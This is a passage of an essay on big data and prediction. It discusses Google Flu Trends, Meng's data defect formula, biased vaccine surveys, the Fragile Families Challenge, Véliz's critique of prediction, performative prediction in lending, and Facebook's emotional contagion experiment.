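Flu Trends first failed within months, when it completely missed H1N1, a new strain that spread outside the normal flu season in 2009. Google's engineers revised the model that year. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was predicting more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. The estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

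In their main criticism of Flu Trends, published in 2014, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues blamed much of the system's trouble on "big data hubris", the assumption that big data can replace ordinary methods of collection and analysis instead of adding to them. Later that year, in *Twitter*, a short reply to other researchers, they said that the problems of Flu Trends were not inherent to big data.

One result was overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its past data along with the real pattern. Flu Trends had 50 million candidate search queries and only 1,152 observations. If one query in a million matched the flu figures closely by chance, there would be 50 such queries, more than the 45 in the model. Checking nine regions and holding back some weeks for testing protects against coincidence, but much less against anything that recurs every winter. High school basketball, which was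 among the top 100 queries, is a winter sport in all nine regions. The held-back weeks could not expose the problem either, because the CDC supplied no figures from outside the flu season. The critics called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector", which explains well why it missed an epidemic in spring.

A media panic explains the later overestimates less well, and the critics pointed instead to changes in Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Someone with a cold might now search for flu treatments because Google had suggested it. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors. The evidence is indirect, since the critics could not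 see Google's records, but a media panic could hardly have lasted for two years. Google had changed the behaviour it was measuring, presumably to improve its service and sell more advertising, which illustrates Van Dijck's point about raw data.

Her point about trust also applies. Google never published its 45 search terms, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model. Outsiders discovered the error only because the CDC had kept up its older, slower count of doctor visits, which enthusiasts had advised health officials to drop.

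The searches did contain useful information, which improved forecasts when combined with the CDC's data. Between 2011 and 2013, Flu Trends had an average error of 0.486 on the critics' measure. A forecast from the CDC's own older reports, a smaller and free dataset, had an error of 0.311. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.232, about a quarter less than the forecast from the CDC's data alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

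### Meng's formula

Flu Trends had too many possible explanations for too few observations. A dataset can also contain a huge number of people and still mislead, because they are the wrong people. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how this happens. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the gap between the average in a dataset and the true average in the population is always

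error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers differ. If everyone gave the same answer, σ would be zero and asking one person would be enough. For a yes-or-no question, σ is highest, at 0.5, when the population splits evenly.

The middle term depends on f, the fraction of the population in the dataset. It is zero when the dataset includes everyone and grows as f shrinks, so with data on a quarter of a million people, the term is much larger for the United States than for a small country.

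The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the dataset. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. If people's answers have nothing to do with their chance of being in the dataset, ρ is close to zero. If people who would say yes are more likely to respond, ρ is positive, and the dataset overstates the yes vote.

To prove the formula, let R be 1 for each person in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The dataset's average is the population average of the product of R and the answer, divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance between R and the answer, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between R and the answer multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ for the answer. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The proof uses only algebra and assumes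 nothing about chance, so the formula holds for any dataset in which the recorded answers are true.

Suppose half of a country's 250 million adults would say yes to a survey question, and 250,000 adults respond. Then f is 0.001 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, which looks negligible, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, so 57.9% of respondents say yes when the true share is 50%.

Such a small ρ causes such a large error because so few people respond. In this example, about 1.16 in every thousand people whose answer is yes respond, compared with 0.84 in every thousand of the rest. The difference would be hard to notice, but it makes people whose answer is yes over a third more likely to be in the data.

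A random sample of only 40 people would typically miss by 7.9 points as well, since 0.5/√40 = 0.079. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the general rule, which is that a biased dataset is worth a random sample of about f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ² people. With the same ρ, larger datasets do better, but slowly:

| People in the dataset (of 250 million) | Error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 7.9 points | 40 |
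| 2.5 million | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 25 million | 0.75 points | 4,400 |
| 125 million | 0.25 points | 40,000 |
| 247.5 million | 0.025 points | 4 million |

The bottom row shows why people trust large datasets. The post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that a dataset covering 99% of the population will be almost exactly right even if the selection was somewhat biased. It is a mistake to expect nearly the same accuracy from a dataset that is large but covers much less of the population.

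The survey of 250,000 also looks far more accurate than it is. The standard calculation, which assumes random selection, gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the pollster would report 57.9% plus or minus 0.2 and be wrong by almost eight points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The dataset alone cannot reveal the error, because calculating ρ requires knowing the true answer from another source.

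The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a large survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than others to say how they would vote, and Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, roughly 1% of eligible voters, would predict Trump's share no better than answers from 400 randomly chosen people who all responded truthfully.

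### The vaccine surveys

During the Covid-19 pandemic, statisticians had an unusual chance to test the formula, because the CDC was counting vaccinations while several surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021), which Meng co-wrote, compared three of these surveys.

| Survey | Answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
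|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margins of error contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

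The difference lay in how each survey found its respondents. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gives a tablet and internet access to people who have none. The Facebook survey, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with the company, invited only a random selection of Facebook's active users. Its statisticians adjusted the results for age and sex but not for education or race. People without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues note that education cannot explain the whole error. The CDC's count was also imperfect, so they repeated the analysis assuming it was wrong by up to 10%.

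The pattern also appeared in India, where the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares it with a designed survey of about 2,700 people, which overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 German surveys were significantly wrong about vaccination among adults under 60, with a median error of 9.8 points.

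The Facebook survey's designers disputed the criticism. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to spot sudden changes in symptoms in each county, which takes tens of thousands of answers a day. A steady bias does little harm to this purpose, just as a clock that is always ten minutes fast still measures an hour correctly.

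They also tested how well the survey ranked the 50 states by vaccination rate. On 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst days, a random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank the states equally well. In most other weeks it would have needed far more, between 15,000 and 20,000 by the summer. An earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues had estimated that the survey was equivalent to a random sample of 20 people, which is too few to rank 50 states.

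This is a good reply, and Meng's own paper supports it, since he writes that data may be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. But the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it correctly showed that vaccination was rising but exaggerated how fast. An official could have used it to decide which state should get help first, but would have been badly misled about whether a state was close to herd immunity.

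### Where more data helps

Even with perfectly random selection, each additional person improves an estimate less than the one before. The typical error of a sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so halving the error takes four times as many people. On an evenly split question, going from 1,000 to 4,000 respondents cuts the error from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8. Going from one million to four million cuts it from 0.05 to 0.025, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

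With biased selection, extra data can make an analyst more confident without making the answer much better. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies Meng's formula to a 2024 presidential election poll that had chosen respondents to resemble a random sample. The poll's errors in predicting Trump's vote share were larger in the states where it had more respondents. If the sampled share of voters and ρ stay the same, a state with four times as many respondents will have an error twice as large relative to its margin of error. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) calls data quality the only one of the formula's three terms that an analyst can control. Meng says that collecting more data also helps, but far less than collecting it better.

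Collecting so much data can still be worthwhile for Google. If the company wants to know how often its own users click on an advertisement for bicycles, those users are the whole population and it records nearly all their clicks, so f is close to 1 and the error almost vanishes. The trouble with Flu Trends began when Google used its searchers to represent everyone with flu. Volume also helps when the task is to imitate the data, as in correcting spelling or translating, because the text people write is both the evidence and what the system is trying to reproduce.

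Meng's formula applies to population averages. He leaves predicting what one person will do, which he considers harder, to another paper. Advertisers, employers and courts mostly want individual predictions, and the evidence on those has to come from tests such as the Fragile Families Challenge, which measured how well rich data can predict individual lives.

### Accuracy and permission

People on both sides often argue as if settling the factual question of whether more data improves an answer also settled the moral question of whether anyone may collect the data. An inaccurate system can be fairly harmless. Flu Trends kept weekly totals for each query, with no names, internet addresses or precise locations, and its purpose was to help doctors prepare. On Nissenbaum's view of privacy, giving a health agency information about symptoms as regional totals is close to the norms of medicine.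 Zuboff would still object that people had searched for their own reasons, not Google's, though it is hard to find anyone who was wronged by the totals.

An accurate system can be much worse than an inaccurate one. The better Mobilewalla is at identifying pregnant women for its segment, the more women it exposes. Critics who rest their case on bad predictions therefore risk seeing their argument used to support the collection if the predictions improve.

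The factual question does bear on the moral one when a company or government says that it needs the data. Often it doesn't need them to answer questions about a whole population. A well-run survey can measure vaccination, unemployment or public opinion by questioning roughly a thousand people, who know that they are taking part and can refuse. This supports Véliz's claim that most of the benefits do not require so much data, at least for statistics about groups. But surveys cost more per answer and cannot follow every county from day to day, so a health department may still have a case for collecting data on a larger scale.

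A dataist can draw the opposite lesson from the formula. If gaps in the data cause the errors, the solution is to record everybody. The arithmetic is correct, and a census works on the same principle. But a national census asks a limited set of questions under a law that a parliament has passed and can change, and that law usually forbids officials to use the answers against respondents. A company that records nearly everyone decides for itself what to record and how to use it.

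## The Fragile Families Challenge: how far data can predict a person's life

A well-run survey can describe a whole population, but a lender or a court wants to know what a particular person will do. In 2017, a Princeton-led research team ran a competition to see how well anyone could make that kind of prediction with unusually good data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that nobody did very well.

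### 160 teams and six outcomes

The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers and the children, tested vocabulary and reading, and took notes on the home and the neighbourhood.

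When Salganik and colleagues planned the competition, the answers from age 15 existed but no outside researcher had seen them. They gave contestants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and the age-15 answers for half of the families. For the other half, the contestants had to predict six things: the child's school grades, the child's grit (roughly, perseverance), eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. A total of 160 teams sent in valid entries, many of them built with machine learning. The organisers scored each entry with

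R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and a score of 0 means predictions no more accurate than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared error is a fifth smaller than from guessing the average, so the typical error is only about a tenth smaller (√0.8 ≈ 0.89).

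Scoring the entries by the share of correct predictions would have made them look better. Only 6% of the families had been evicted, so a forecast that no family would be evicted is right 94% of the time but useless. However, R² values are hard to compare between rare and common events, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out.

An expert had built a simple model from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or a closely related measure, at age 9. This model did almost as well as the winners and better than many other entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them hardly improved accuracy. Every team predicted badly for a few families, usually those furthest from the average, such as families whose children had very high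 or very low grades.

A prediction with a low R² can still be commercially valuable. Suppose one caregiver in five loses a job, and a model correctly sorts caregivers into two equal groups with risks of 29% and 11%. Its R² is only 0.05 (0.09² divided by 0.2 × 0.8), but an insurer selling job-loss cover to thousands of people could profit greatly from knowing which group each customer is in. Yet 71% of the high-risk group would keep their jobs, so the model is a poor reason to treat any one of them as about to lose their job. In the bicycle example, knowing who cycles raised the platform's income by a quarter, even though the R² of the click predictions is about 0.02. An advertising company can earn a lot from predictions that are far too weak to justify a decision about somebody's home or liberty.

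### Bella, Charles and the limits of more data

To find out why the predictions were so poor, some of the organisers and their colleagues went to talk to 40 of the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, concentrated on school grades, and deliberately chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model expected. They split the error of any prediction into two parts:

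expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

Two of the children, Bella and Charles, got poor grades after events that no record of them up to the age of nine could have contained. Bella's parents had married soon after her birth and both had steady jobs. After the last survey that the contestants could use, her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to fail at school. Charles attended an online school, and the best model predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4. He got 1.75, because in the one term that counted he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped this.

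In other cases the survey left something out. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school every morning while Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but the survey had no question about such neighbours. Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but Hennessey could only describe herself as "not very close" to her mother, because that was the most negative answer on the form.

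It is easy to explain an outcome this way after the event, but many children lose a parent without failing at school. A study of forty families also cannot show how much of the error each cause produces. The trade-off between the two errors applies more widely, and it counts against the belief that more data is always better. Data on more people reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because hardly any two people then look alike. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no answers, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues accept that companies and governments hold data on many more people, and that how well those data predict has to be tested by experiment.

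### Bigger datasets and newer models

The six outcomes the organisers chose do not seem to have been unusually difficult to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to try to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

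The best predictions were for outcomes that change slowly or follow a regular course, such as height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63). Even for these, elaborate methods added little. A model using only the child's sex and height relative to other children at age nine predicted height at 15 as well as the winning model did. Across all the outcomes, the elaborate methods typically gained 0.01 over a model with a single variable.

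A Dutch competition tested what government records could add to predictions about people's lives. For *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models learned from official records on about four million people, others from a survey of about a thousand. The organisers used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were right with the share of people with a new child that it identified. The best model scored 0.59 with the official records and 0.76 with the survey. Births were more common among the survey's respondents, which accounts for part of the gap, but the model trained on official records also did worse when both predicted for the same people.

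The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the organisers removed the answer from two of the better models, the other variables could not make up for it. Much of the accuracy therefore came from one question, which people could decline to answer. This supports Véliz's view that most benefits do not require so much data. Chance also limits prediction, because two couples who want a child equally may conceive months apart or not at all. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and estimated that even the best possible model would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey.

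Newer methods gave mixed results. A language model and another neural network that learned from the sequence of events in people's lives both scored 0.57 on the Dutch records, slightly below an older method. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in Germany and used it to predict the next event in a person's life and the age at which it would happen. It got both right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for the best older method. Most of the gain was in timing, since the model predicted the right event in 61.6% of cases and the older method in 58.2%. The next event is also often easy to guess, for example when the end of military service follows its start. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the 2020 scores as permanent, particularly since Cantrell and colleagues did not test language models.

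### What the same kind of data gives away

Personal data can still reveal a lot about people. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski and his colleagues used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to estimate their sexual orientation, religion, politics, drug use and personality. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time, and given a Democrat and a Republican, 85% of the time. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica later offered this kind of inference to political campaigns.

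Picking gay men out of a crowd is harder. Suppose 50 of 1,000 men are gay, and a model of roughly this quality finds 80% of them but also flags 20% of the others. It would flag 40 gay men and 190 heterosexual ones. In a country where the police persecute gay men, all 230 would be in danger. A more accurate model would endanger fewer heterosexual men, but it would also make it more certain that the men it flagged were gay.

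Language models have made it cheap to infer personal facts from what people write online, because they need no special training data. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, had models read real Reddit profiles and infer facts such as location, income and sex. The models were right on the first guess up to 85% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used software agents that also collect a pseudonymous user's posts and assemble the profile.

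Deleting what people say about themselves does not stop a model from inferring their personal traits. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and deleted messages stating details such as their age or sex. A language model given the remaining messages reached F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It relied on stereotypes, taking technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone over 45. Its guesses therefore expose people who fit the stereotypes and give others a false profile. The model was open and much weaker than today's best, so newer models can probably infer more.

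These results are consistent with the poor scores in the Fragile Families Challenge, because a person's religion or sex is already settled and has left traces in what she writes, while her grades in six years' time depend partly on things that have not happened. A company therefore doesn't answer a complaint about privacy by saying that its systems can't really predict people. On the control account of privacy, a person suffers a serious loss when a fact about her is inferred, because she never had the chance to withhold it.

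### Véliz's case against prediction

In *Prophecy* (2026), Carissa Véliz turns from the collection of data to its purpose, prediction, which she calls digital technology's "other great sin". In a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, she argues that we would be less interested in surveilling people if we were not trying to predict their lives. She also argues that claims about the future are not facts, that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling, and that predicting is often a way of exercising power.

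She writes that "facts belong to the present and the past" because what has not happened does not exist yet. The writer Martin Cohen disputes this in *The Philosopher*'s *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). He replies that two and two will still make four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east. The dispute goes back to Aristotle, who asked whether it is already true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

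Véliz does not need to win the argument over whether forecasts are facts. Even if there is no fact yet about whether a woman will repay a loan, it can be well established that about 90% of people in her position repay, and a bank needs only that. A lender may well agree that his forecasts are not facts and keep lending by them. As Cohen reads her, Véliz accepts calculable probabilities for some things but not for human beings. That goes too far, since the Dutch models identified future parents much better than chance.

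A better objection is that the refusal is unfair, because the applicant has not defaulted on anything and the bank is treating her according to what other people did. Stories like Bella's and Charles's show how much can happen between a record and an outcome. This objection applies even if claims about the future count as facts.

### A bank that never learns it was wrong

A loan example makes the claim about self-fulfilment more precise. A bank lends $1,000 for a year, earns $200 if the borrower repays and loses $800 if she defaults. If p is the chance of repayment, the bank's expected profit in dollars is 200p − 800(1 − p), or 1,000p − 800, so it should lend whenever p is above 80%.

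The bank has lent to ten freelancers, and three defaulted. Its model puts freelancers' chance of repayment at 70%, and the bank refuses them all from then on. In fact 90% of freelancers would repay, and three or more defaults among ten such people happen by bad luck about 7% of the time. The model also overestimates shop workers, putting their chance at 90% when it is 75%. The bank lends to shop workers, sees the defaults and corrects the model. It gets no new data on freelancers because it no longer lends to them, so years later its records still contain only the original ten. If the bank checks its model against the loans it has made, the model looks excellent.

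Machine learning usually assumes that the distribution D of people and outcomes is fixed, and engineers look for the model h with the smallest average error on D. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt dropped this assumption in 2020 and called the result performative prediction. In this setting, using the model changes the distribution to D(h), so the model's score depends on a distribution that it helped to create. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) emphasises that the distribution may respond to the model in almost any way.

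The bank's prediction about the freelancers is untested rather than confirmed, because refused applicants never get a chance to repay. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The bank could fix it cheaply by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, and it has a financial reason to do so, since freelancers would earn it $100 each on average.

Now suppose the bank lends to everyone but charges more interest to those it considers risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Say the actual default rate is 5% plus half of the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 20%, then 15% default. If it updates its prediction to 15%, then 12.5% default. With further updates, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 10%. If the bank had predicted 0%, only 5% would have defaulted.

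The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that effects like this made economic forecasting impossible, since publishing a forecast would always change the outcome. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), later scholars replied that some forecast, like the 10% here, will match the outcome it causes, provided that outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that such events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, whatever effect the predictions have, but adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. This gives Véliz a strong reply to a company that defends its model by its track record, since the bank's 10% forecast is perfectly accurate even though the bank itself caused half of those defaults.

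Critics can consistently hold that predictions about people are unreliable and that they come true, because a poor forecast can become accurate once a bank or an employer acts on it. Nobody acted on the forecasts in the Fragile Families Challenge, so they could not influence the children's lives.

### Power, protection and human judges

Véliz writes that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". The loan example partly supports her. A neighbour's doubt that a freelancer will repay changes nothing, but a bank with the same doubt decides whether she gets the money. The prediction's effect is greater if all lenders buy their scores from one company, like the employers in Véliz's example who share a hiring algorithm.

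Véliz applies the same suspicion to technology executives' forecasts about artificial intelligence. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she advises readers to ask who is predicting and who stands to gain. That is sensible, but a forecast can serve somebody's interests and still be right. Cohen objects to her advice to enjoy missing out on the prophets' trickery because, he argues, people trying to stop the bombing of civilians or protect nature from governments have to care about possible futures and about power. He also thinks she relies on statistical predictions herself, citing her example of two random Americans who jointly earn $10 million, one of whom probably earns nearly all of it. But that estimate is about the present, so it is consistent with her view.

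Many forecasts are also meant to protect people, and they succeed when people act on them and prevent the predicted event. Drivers who hear that a traffic jam is expected take another road, and the jam may not form. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift* (2024) gives the example of patient monitoring in intensive care, where the system predicts a danger so that staff can prevent it. If they succeed, the records will show that patients with those warning signs usually survived. The forecasts that helped save them will then look inaccurate, and a model retrained on these records may learn to ignore the signs.

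Predictions about people are therefore not always self-fulfilling. Whether they are depends on what the recipient does with the forecast, and on whether the recipient wants to prevent the outcome or only avoid its consequences. Véliz, in The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, recommends preparation over prediction, but a hospital can hardly decide how many beds to prepare without estimating how many patients will come.

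The other reply is that people predict too. Doctors, landlords and judges did it long before computers, and the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules usually do at least as well as experts. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40%, with no more crime and smaller racial disparities. As with the bank, nobody knows what the people who were turned down would have done, in this case the defendants who were jailed. To make the estimate, the researchers used the fact that some judges release more people than others.

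In that case, getting rid of the model would mean more people in jail based on a judge's private prediction. A loan officer who distrusts freelancers also never learns that he was wrong. But a freelancer he turns down can try another officer, and loses that chance if every lender uses the same scoring system. The critics' case is strongest against uniform predictions that nobody can appeal, whether a machine or an official rulebook produces them.

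### When predictions should not decide

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2024) draw a narrower conclusion than Véliz. They criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their examples include COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. They argue that such systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

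Records seldom contain what the decision-maker cares about. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but it can only count arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. Even an accurate prediction does not settle what to do. If a defendant is likely to miss his hearing because he has no car, the court can jail him or pay his bus fare, and the score doesn't show which is better. Defendants can also only contest a decision if somebody explains and reconsiders it, which takes much of the time the system was supposed to save.

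They put the burden of proof on the developers, though they do not reject every decision made this way. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, similarly want agencies to ask, before building a tool, whether it would measure what it should. Salganik and colleagues recommend checking whether a complex model is accurate enough for its purpose, whether it beats a simple model or an expert, and whether the improvement is worth the cost.

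Defenders can fairly object that human judges would fail many of these tests. A model should therefore be compared with both human judges and alternatives that involve less prediction, such as a rule about past conduct that people can know in advance and dispute. That comparison may still favour the model in the bail example, but it is much less likely to favour one for a child's future grades, where four variables predict nearly as well as thousands.

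This criticism does not apply to most advertising. Someone who sees an advertisement for bicycles instead of insurance loses very little, though she could lose more by missing one for a job or a loan. If behavioural advertising threatens her autonomy, it must do so by influencing what she wants and does.

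## Facebook's emotion experiment: manipulation and personal autonomy

In January 2012 Facebook changed which of their friends' posts several hundred thousand people saw, to test whether this would affect the emotions they expressed, and found a very small effect. Critics see the experiment as a warning that a platform can influence people without their knowledge. Defenders can reply that such a small influence threatens nobody's autonomy.

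### One week in January

Facebook's News Feed shows people a selection of their friends' posts because there are usually more than anyone could read. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, and they reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). "Emotional contagion" means the spread of feelings from one person to another.

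Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive or negative words. By this count, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. From 11 to 18 January, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a participant opened her feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on her user ID. The hidden posts stayed on her friends' own pages and might appear the next time she opened her feed. The experiment did not affect private messages.

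Hiding posts also shortens a feed, which might itself change what people write, so each of the two experimental groups had its own control group. Hiding 10% of the positive posts in someone's feed removed 4.68% of all the posts in it, so the matching control group lost 4.68% of all posts at random. The 689,003 participants did not know they were taking part. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the researchers counted the emotional words in what they wrote.

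| What Facebook hid | Positive words, as a share of all words | Negative words, as a share of all words | Words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | down 0.10 points | up 0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Some negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points | 99.7% |

Participants averaged about 200 words each, so the largest change in emotional language was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. Relative to the normal variation between people, the effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. The drop in how much people wrote was much larger. Participants who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less, or six or seven words each, and a company that sells advertising around people's posts has good reason to care about that.

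The researchers drew conclusions about people's moods from the words in their posts. A word list counts "happy" as positive even in "not happy", and people may match the tone of the posts around them without feeling any different. Kramer and his co-authors argued that copying could not explain everything, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. That argument is reasonable, but this effect was small too. They also argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

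Researchers have studied the same question without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which Kramer also co-authored, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. For *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), Ferrara and Yang observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week, and chose not to manipulate content because of the ethical concerns about the Facebook experiment. These studies make it more plausible that emotions spread online, but they cannot show what a particular change to a feed would do, which is what Facebook wanted to know.

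### Consent and the habit of testing

The published paper says that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy and that all users gave informed consent by accepting that policy when they opened an account. Few readers accepted this argument. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the outrage centred on the lack of any consent beyond the standard terms and the lack of meaningful ethical review by anyone outside the company.

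The ethics review failed because Cornell and Facebook each had a reason to leave it to the other. Cornell's ethics board decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US government's rules on human research. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, told Retraction Watch that the data had presumably existed before the researchers applied to Cornell's board. Yet the paper lists all three authors, including the two from Cornell, as designers of the research.

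The journal did not retract the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook had been under no obligation to follow the Common Rule and that publishing had been appropriate. But he called it "a matter of concern" that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook's main defence was that it tests its product all the time. The paper describes the feed's ranking system as one the company "continually develops and tests" to show people what they will find relevant and engaging. When the story broke, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, called the experiment part of the ongoing research companies do, and apologised for communicating it badly.

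This defence is stronger than the apology suggests. Every feed leaves something out, so Facebook had no neutral version to tamper with. If the company had decided to show everyone fewer sad posts, without a control group, hardly anyone would have called it an experiment, although it would have affected far more people and nobody would have learned anything from it. The question was also worth studying, because some psychologists suspected that seeing friends' happy posts made people feel worse. The results pointed the other way.

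But this only justifies running tests without telling the participants if there was no other way to run them. Telling people beforehand might have spoiled the results, but Facebook could have told them afterwards without that risk and let them withdraw their data. The paper mentions only one condition for selection, using Facebook in English, so the group that saw fewer cheerful posts presumably included people with depression. An average effect of a fifth of a word doesn't show how the experiment affected them.

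### What the company could see

In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook strategy documents about teenagers. According to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the report said that the company could monitor posts, pictures and other activity in real time and work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said that it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers, and that the analysis relied on anonymous, aggregated data. According to the paper, it did not deny that it could target them this way.

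The experiment and the documents each show part of what critics fear. In the experiment, Facebook secretly influenced people, but it chose them by user ID, without looking for weak moments. The documents describe a way of finding weak moments but contain no evidence that Facebook or an advertiser ever exploited them. An advertiser who combined secret influence with this method could wait until a girl felt worthless and then show her a diet product.

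### Manipulation as hidden influence

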